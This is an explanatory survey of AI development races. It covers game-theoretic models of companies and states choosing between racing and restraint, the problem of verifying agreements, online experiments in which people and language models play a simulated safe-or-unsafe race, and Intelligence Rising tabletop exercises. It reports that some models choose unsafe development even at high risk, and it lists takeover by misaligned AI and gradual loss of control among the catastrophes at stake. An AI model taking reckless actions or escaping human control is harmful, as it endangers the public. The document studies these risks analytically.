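Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would respond by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and without that response the risk would fall further. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to about 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

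A reduction of 21 percentage points is worthwhile even if the companies don't slow down. Auditors would have more effect if they could stop work that was too dangerous, but the accord doesn't give them that power. The AI Futures Project proposes a legal limit on each company's risk, with outside assessors estimating the risk. Developers would have to slow down whenever they couldn't show that they were under the limit.

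### How far to trust the numbers

Gan acknowledges that the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. He takes them, along with the number of companies, from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to keep AI under control. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then chooses κ to produce that figure. The contest contributes so much to the racing threshold mostly because of this choice. Discounting and the hazard externality come to only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest of the 8.3%. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to a real AI company.

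With a lower level of danger, the contest matters less:

| Assumed risk at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing developer's threshold, a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because developers would go faster than the assumed race even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of only 5% to 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future. But someone who puts the full-speed risk at 10% should expect little from removing the contest alone. A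 common rule would still slow the developers somewhat, since at full speed an extra month would be worth 0.63%, which is more than 0.25%. Complete sharing would also slow them, because it too removes the hazard externality.

The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress. If developers learned nothing from a year of it, every extra month would only prolong their exposure to danger. V would be negative at any speed, and even under a common rule, the best choice would be to go as fast as possible. Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another AI Futures Project judgement, but it concerned the legal limit on risk, not a pause. If safety knowledge grew at three-quarters of the rate he assumes, racing developers would spend 95% of their compute on research and face an 89% risk.

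The calibration fails when the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50% research a stable choice. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so an additional month of exposure adds more risk and delay is worth less. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals spent 50% would do better by cutting its own share almost to zero or raising it to the maximum. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since the AI Futures forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, companies still race, choosing the maximum, and the takeoff takes seven months with a 77% risk. With a 36-month takeoff the calibration works again, and the common rule lengthens the takeoff to 84 months with a 4% risk.

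Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of it himself. Readers can verify the threshold formulas by hand, but the months and percentages depend on the code. His numerical checks also don't prove that each race has only one possible outcome. The developers in his model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't respond to one another's progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms do respond to one another's progress and can also hide their newest capabilities for a while.

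The model's largest omission is everyone outside the companies. Its developers care about what their businesses will be worth at the end, and the common rule adds those values up. The rule leaves out customers, who would wait years longer for better medicines or cheaper services, and counting them would favour a faster pace. It also ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the rest of humanity, which would be a reason to go slower. The resulting 69 months therefore isn't an estimate of what would be best for society. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, so his 6% doesn't include any gradual disempowerment after that point.

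## Whether rivals can hold back without merging

Unlike the developers in Gan's model, real companies can watch a rival and slow down only if it does too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask what makes such coordination hard. If rivals can coordinate while remaining separate, they have less need to pool their work.

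### Two companies that can change speed at any time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, gives the clearest conditions for rivals to hold back without merging. In its model, two companies each choose a speed of AI development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which covers alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. Whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

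The paper compares a racing policy, under which both companies always go at full speed, with a pacing policy. Under the pacing policy, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader does whatever serves it best, which may mean waiting. Once the companies are level and safety has caught up, they advance together at the same rate as safety.

Suppose the companies are equally advanced and exactly as advanced as safety allows. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. Racing together is therefore better for them only if the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β), exceeds the hazard. If one company is ahead and its rival will race regardless, slowing down briefly reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α but spares it the hazard in the meantime. β drops out because the rival's progress hurts the leader either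 way.

These two amounts are the cutoffs in the paper's main result. The table's invented figures assume that a year at full speed raises a company's own profits by 65% and lowers its rival's by 36% (α = 0.5, β = 0.45), and that safety advances at half of full speed.

| Hazard | With the invented figures | Racing policy | Pacing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | under 2.5% a year | Equilibrium | No equilibrium keeps level companies pacing forever |
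| Between the cutoffs | 2.5% to 25% | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | over 25% | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

"Equilibrium" has a stricter meaning here than in the simple two-speed game. It requires that neither company could gain by changing course from any position, including positions that never arise in practice.

The paper calls the high-hazard region "pacing only", but the theorem shows only that the pacing policy is an equilibrium there and that racing from every position is not. Companies may still race there. Even under the pacing policy, a leader keeps racing if safety has fallen too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up is no longer worthwhile. Restraint is therefore easier to start early, before safety has fallen that far behind.

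In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival follows the pacing policy instead, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes competition between the United States and China as a similar problem, a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after rabbits.

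Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies that keep to its speed give up less growth. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the table would fall to 0.5% and 5%. These figures assume the hazard is the same however far AI is ahead of safety. If the hazard instead rises steadily with that gap, racing may remain an equilibrium even when safety research is very fast.

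### Hidden progress

Companies often use new models internally for months before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers the case where each company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A company that has promised to pace can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead that it will never lose. The prospect of a race afterwards deters cheating only if the secret lead is small enough. With the same invented figures and a discount rate of 10% a year, the paper's formula gives these limits:

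| Yearly hazard while AI is ahead of safety | Longest secrecy at which pacing is still stable |
|---|---|
| Under 2.5% | Pacing is never stable |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any length |

A company that fears disaster can tolerate a lot of secrecy from its rivals, but one that thinks the danger is only just worth avoiding needs to learn what they are doing almost immediately. The paper suggests shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outside testers who follow a company's internal research.

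Evaluators would help companies keep to a slow pace but wouldn't make them choose it. In this version of the model, it is a Nash equilibrium for two evenly matched companies to both race, at every level of danger. If one slows down while the other keeps racing, the AI frontier moves just as fast, so the company that slowed loses profits without making anyone safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* found that risk was lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. This seems to contradict the benefit of openness, but the teams in its model chose their safety level only once, so they had no later chance to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach. Knowing a rival's position could therefore only tempt them to cut corners.

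### Waiting for the other side to stop

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never start again, and that the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the danger outweighs the gain from getting further ahead of a rival that has stopped. A company can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone.

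Slow detection weakens this reasoning. The company that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing. If detection takes long enough on average, one equilibrium is that neither company ever stops. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. This is a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer losses while each waits for the other to give up. The wait is short when detection is fast, because the company that stops second gains only what it can earn before it learns that the first has stopped.

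Even slow detection can be enough to rule out an endless race. In one example by Fudenberg and Koh, with their discount rate of 0.1 read as yearly, racing forever is an equilibrium only if a company takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. But the example assumes that each year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster and that each company is certain its rival is rational.

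Doubt about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each company suspect that the other is irrational and would never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is an endless race. A moderate improvement in monitoring can even make matters worse. Suppose, with the same numbers, that each company sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes three years on average, rational companies can both stop immediately. If it takes one year, every equilibrium is an endless race, because the wait for proof that the rival has stopped is now short enough to be tempting. If it takes six months, stopping becomes possible again, because a company that stops first doesn't have to wait long for the other to follow.

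How much danger restrains companies also depends on whether it ends when development stops. If advanced AI left a permanent background risk, a company would weigh the gain from continuing only against the risk that continuing adds. A company that already expected a disaster would have little future profit to protect and would be more willing to race.

### What a merger would add

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched companies earn more if both race than if both pace, so a merged company that cared only about profit would race too. Between the cutoffs, a merger would help because there would be no rival whose intentions were in doubt, and partners sharing one laboratory could hide nothing from each other. But anything that convinced each company that the other would pace could have the same effect while reducing competition less.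 A merger would add the least above the upper cutoff.

Those conclusions come from a model with two companies and one kind of disaster. With more companies, each would have to watch all the others, and one that cared less about the danger could lead all the others to stop holding back. The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If safety researchers need the newest AI systems, as many developers claim, pacing would slow their work too.

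### When a moratorium suits both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine two states that could each build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. A state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Four variables determine which it prefers:

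- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. A C of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead matters. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

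A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds of winning by a factor of e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1

The table applies these conditions to the paper's hardest case, where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). It shows which values of C lead to each outcome.

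| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Both race | Only the laggard races | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

A government would pause in every row of the table if it considered losing control of AI ten times as bad as winning is good, but it would race in every row if it considered losing control only as bad as winning is good. Between these extremes, a moratorium can fail because each government fears that the other will race, or because the government that is behind sees the leader's caution as its only chance to overtake.

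Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to race is greatest when states are level, while an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The calculation gives some support to both. Of the three gaps in the table, parity is where mutual restraint becomes possible at the lowest cost, 1.6, but also where mutual racing remains possible up to the highest cost, 8.9. Level rivals can thus agree to stop more easily than unequal ones, but they have more to fear if they don't trust each other.

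Lower stakes and more uncertainty both favour a moratorium. At parity, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. A government is therefore hardest to restrain when it is sure that it knows how to build superintelligence and that winning would settle everything.

The model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be in reality. One of the two states always wins, even when both pause, so the paper's "moratorium" is a slower contest that ends with perfectly safe superintelligence. Neither state loses anything from the delay or has to consider that the safety problem might remain unsolved. The states also choose only once, so the model doesn't cover what happens if one of them cheats later. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life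 Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the network of government AI safety institutes. But President Trump has rescinded that order, as China-US Focus notes. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, his administration has also narrowed the safety institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment, where it recognises that catastrophic harm might occur. The US government has become less interested in regulating AI in general, but we can't infer from this how bad it thinks a loss of control would be.

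If governments think disaster is very unlikely, they may not have a coordination problem. In a comment on the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that both sides can prefer a race to a mutual pause when a state would gain more from winning than it would lose from being beaten.

### The case for staying ahead

The strongest reason to race is that the winner might dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes this view but explains the reasoning behind it. AGI could do most work, including research and military planning, so the first country to control it could turn an economic lead into a military one. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could soon become too large to close. An authoritarian government in that position might end free elections well beyond its own borders, and nobody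 would be strong enough to reverse it. For someone who believes this, losing the race is an existential catastrophe. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones.

A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend months testing a dangerous system and still finish first. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, which suggests that the United States has such a lead and that a pause by American companies alone would use it up. Alignment researchers may also need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing development could slow their work too. Delay would also postpone new medicines and other benefits.

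Supporters of racing can accept that mutual restraint would be better and still reject it because they couldn't tell whether the other side was keeping its word. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, made this argument on Fox News in September 2026. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, nobody could check whether it honoured a promise: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". A missile silo is visible from space, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same as one serving customers, and better algorithms can advance AI without any new buildings. The United States also has a free press and employees who can speak out, so China would probably find it easier to hide a breach, and an agreement might restrain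 only the side that kept it.

### Three replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racing view as a version of the simple two-speed game. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. If racing alone were worth less than 3, each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and the game would become a stag hunt. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether winning a race is better for the winner than shared restraint.

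Their first argument is that racing endangers the winner too. They list five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller shocks, and the gradual loss of control described by Kulveit and colleagues. These depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 5% chance (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 23%. However, we can't tell from this argument how much racing adds to each risk, and some of the risks would remain at a slower pace. For example, firms would still have reasons to replace people with AI.

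The danger of preventive war is especially awkward for supporters of racing. A government that expects AGI to give a rival complete dominance has a strong reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. The danger to a country visibly close to AGI therefore grows with the advantage that AGI is expected to bring.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone. If the loser could catch up in time, coming second would be only a temporary setback. In the moratorium model, this would reduce W and make restraint easier. Their doubt is in tension with their warning about preventive war, since a state that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. But a government could still start a war if it wrongly believed that the winner would dominate everyone.

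Finally, they argue that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible because each side can influence what the other does. An American effort to win could give China a reason to hurry that it would otherwise lack. This is a good answer to fatalism about racing, but it doesn't guarantee that if one government holds back, its rival will too.

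Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The formal models support this only under certain conditions. Racing can be rational for governments that see little danger, and both racing and restraint are rational for governments that see moderate danger.

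### How much verification is enough

Martin and Kelly answer the verification objection in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). They argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman similarly proposes a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

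In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, inspectors have to catch a breach before the cheat gains a lead worth having. In the invented example, that meant within 3.5 months or within nearly four years, depending on the hazard. An inspector who could find only very large secret training projects might be adequate for badly frightened governments but useless for mildly concerned ones. Sacks's objection instead treats verification as something a country either has or lacks. It is strongest if small teams can make large advances in secret, since counting chips would not reveal those.

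Rivals can sometimes hold back without inspecting each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier limit on the role of AI that the US and Chinese governments each adopted because they thought it was a good idea. They negotiated only when and how to announce it. This kind of restraint is stable because neither side wants to do what it gives up. It could work for some especially dangerous uses of AI, but is less likely to cover general AI progress, which both governments want.

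An American lead is harder to reconcile with mutual restraint than its supporters suggest. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said the United States must protect its lead and called for cooperation with China on safety. But under the pacing policy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the trailing company keeps racing until it catches up. In the moratorium model, the laggard pauses alongside the frontrunner only if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 at parity, or 3.6 when the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A lead might therefore be most useful as something to trade for verified limits.

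### What each side must assume

Those who want to win the race must assume that, whatever their own side does, the rival will either race or cheat on an agreement undetected for long enough to matter. They must also assume that finishing first brings a lasting advantage, and that a rival who believes this too won't attack before they finish. If they justify racing by saying that a lead gives time for safety work, they must expect the winner to use that time for precautions instead of extending its lead.

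Those who favor restraint between separate rivals must assume that both sides consider the danger large compared with the prize, and that slowing down gives safety research time to catch up. They must also assume that breaches will be discovered before they produce a decisive lead, and that whoever is ahead will let others draw closer. One side's sincere fear of disaster is not enough if the other side doesn't share it or doubts that it is sincere.

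All of this restraint comes from fear of a disaster that would strike the rivals themselves. Gradual disempowerment might not frighten them in the same way, because profits and tax revenue could keep growing while people lost influence.

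## Experiments with people and AI systems in simulated races

Formal models show when rivals should hold back, based on the balance of danger and reward, but real people may respond to something else. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by pairing strangers online as rival technology companies. In every round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. An Unsafe choice endangered only the company that made it, so the experiment tests how competition affects people's choices but leaves out the danger that one company's unsafe development poses to others.

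### The rules of the race

In each round, a Safe company advances 1 step and an Unsafe one advances 1.5. The two companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company loses 1 point for its precautions. Each therefore earns 1 if both are Safe and 2 if both are Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The company with more steps wins 100 points, and a tie gives each company 50. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the experimental group. A company that loses the race keeps its points, however many Unsafe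 choices it made.

Here is an invented race with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | A | B | Steps so far (A, B) | Points so far (A, B) | Setback risk (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1, 1.5 | 0.6, 2.4 | 0%, 60% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5, 3 | 2.6, 4.4 | 30%, 60% |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4, 4 | 5.0, 5.0 | 40%, 40% |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5, 5 | 7.4, 5.6 | 45%, 30% |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6.5, 6 | 8.4, 6.6 | 36%, 24% |

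If the race ends here, A has 108.4 points and a 36% chance of losing them all, which is worth 69.4 on average. B keeps its 6.6. If B had chosen Unsafe in round 5, the companies would have tied, each with 58 points and the same 36% risk, for an average of 37.1. On average, B would have ended up about 30 points better off and A about 32 worse off.

The next table gives the average points from always making the same choice. It follows the payoff formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han.

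| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a company earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. When the maximum is 60% or 90%, a company that can only be always Safe or always Unsafe does best by matching its rival, as in a stag hunt. But a company can also mix its choices, and against a rival that is always Safe, choosing Unsafe in just one of nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even with a 90% maximum, that one choice carries only a 10% risk and raises average earnings from 59 to 99. A small lead therefore matters much more than in Gan's model, where a month's lead improves a developer's odds by only about 8%.

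### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time. Of the 338 people in the main analysis, 44% were South African and 11% were Polish. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, and the 100-point prize was worth £2. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute for research on safety in AI races.

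Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered a comparison between the 60% and 90% groups. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. Instead, from round 2 onwards, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, a negligible difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. This may be partly because the two groups faced similar incentives, since matching a rival paid best in both.

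The researchers added the 10% group after the other two had finished, having seen that people's behaviour differed from their predictions. People in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups. This result is less reliable because the group started later and because 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and for the influence that paired players have on each other.

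People's general taste for risk didn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. If players copy safe choices as well as unsafe ones, restraint could spread as well as haste, which is roughly what companies need to pace each other. However, another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more aggressive throughout, found a smaller effect that fell just short of statistical significance.

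The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. If both companies had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in two others. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han call the finding exploratory and say it doesn't establish cause and effect, so "drives" is too strong a word in the title.

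The study also can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant faced a rival and the same prize. Unsafe earned more points in each round even before counting the prize, so some people might have chosen it just for those points.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play this game. The main comparison with people covered seven models, each playing against a copy of itself: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most of these are small, cheap models, although the paper's subtitle calls them "frontier" systems.

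Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Sonnet 5 22%, Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. Pham and colleagues also report how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each risk level. The human figures below leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
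|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 12% |
| 60% | 56% | 71% | 80% | 72% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 56% | 63% | 70% | 54% | 57% | 15% |

The subtitle also refers to "extreme policies", which Pham and colleagues don't define. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, and several models followed rules that produced nearly the same choice every time. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, so its average was moderate even though its choices at those levels were extreme. People varied far more, and at every risk level some hardly ever chose Unsafe while others nearly always did.

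An extreme rule can be reasonable. With a maximum risk of 10%, two companies that always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two that always choose Safe. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose Unsafe 70% of the time even when the maximum was 90%. At that level, two companies that always choose Unsafe average 7 points each, compared with 59 if they always choose Safe.

Pham and colleagues also used a program to group similar races and found eleven patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Opus 5 showed only two. A result like this was likely because the study compared 340 different people with 60 records of one model playing itself. A single person who played 60 times might also show only a few patterns.

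It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also varied with the story around the game, even when the rules were the same. It chose Unsafe about a third of the time with some stories and never with others. The larger models can probably keep track of a race better, but a sensible-looking choice doesn't prove that a model has done so.

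Instructions had a very large effect on the models' choices. The researchers told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-nano the increase was 98 points, whereas raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed the share by only 1 point. If companies let AI agents make decisions about safety, their owners' instructions could matter more than how dangerous the work is.

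### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. The share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies, although the formal models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that each added rival should lead to more haste.

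However, they are a poor test of that prediction. The companies divide 4 points a round regardless of how many there are, so if all of them are Safe, each earns 1 point a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. Adding companies therefore lowered the payoff from being Safe as well as increasing the number of rivals. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

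The effect of falling behind is hard to measure in these larger races. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that companies which often choose Unsafe tend to become leaders, so a company's position partly reflects its own past behaviour. The human experiment has the same problem, which researchers could avoid by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

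### Role-played races

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI, players can talk, sign agreements and merge, which players in the online game couldn't do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 players formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which stands for two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers. It can keep either decision secret.

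The players included students, as well as staff from AI companies, think tanks and insurers. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI risk.

Cooperation was rare even among these players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a "few" games, without giving an exact count. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity then broke the agreement. In one example, a company signs a treaty to stop advancing AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Joint development was the closest that any of these exercises came to pooling, but it had trouble meeting the condition that neither partner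 keep a private programme.

Companies usually cooperated only after a government had nationalised them or formed a partnership with them. States were most likely to cooperate when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on thorough verification. Negotiations that began late, under time pressure, usually failed. Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often led to better outcomes. But no team that had such a system delayed deploying it because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

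In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. This is the preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a safe outcome would often require an agreement in advance that the winner would let other states keep their independence.

These accounts rest on the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game, and who had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Their rules influenced the results, because they designed the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early. To find out whether a treaty held, a facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to cheat, which may have prompted players to consider cheating. Players also faced no real consequences if the game ended badly. The games are useful for discovering how an agreement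 might fail, but not for estimating how often real ones would.

### From private danger to a shared catastrophe

In the online game, a company can escape all danger by losing, but a real company that lost the race would still suffer if the winner's AI caused a catastrophe. This shared risk could make people less careful, because being careful alone would not protect them, or more careful, if they didn't want to harm others. We can't learn from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

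The people who run AI companies also have far more at stake than £2, and they have boards, lawyers and reputations to consider. The tendency to copy a rival may well carry over to real companies, since they watch each other closely, but the effect probably won't be the same size.

Researchers could test pooling by slightly changing the online game so that each company received 50 points regardless of which finished first, and both faced the setback risk from their own Unsafe choices. If the maximum setback risk were 60%, a company that always chose Safe would average 55 to 59 points over nine rounds, depending on its partner, while one that always chose Unsafe would average 27 to 29. If the maximum were 10%, always choosing Unsafe would still score slightly higher.

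If people in the 60% version still chose Unsafe about half the time, the pooling claim would be doubtful, because they would be hurrying even though there was no prize to win. A harder test would let either partner leave at any time and compete for the full 100 points.

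## What developers and governments did under competition

Players in the online race could win £2. In 2026 several AI developers faced a similar choice with their businesses at stake, after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Some stopped while rivals carried on, though only for weeks, which suggests that the pressure to race was not overwhelming.

### A promise to pause, with a condition

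Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards when its models reach set levels of capability and risk. Anthropic used to promise in the policy that it would pause development if those safeguards weren't ready, but a rewrite that took effect in February 2026 dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

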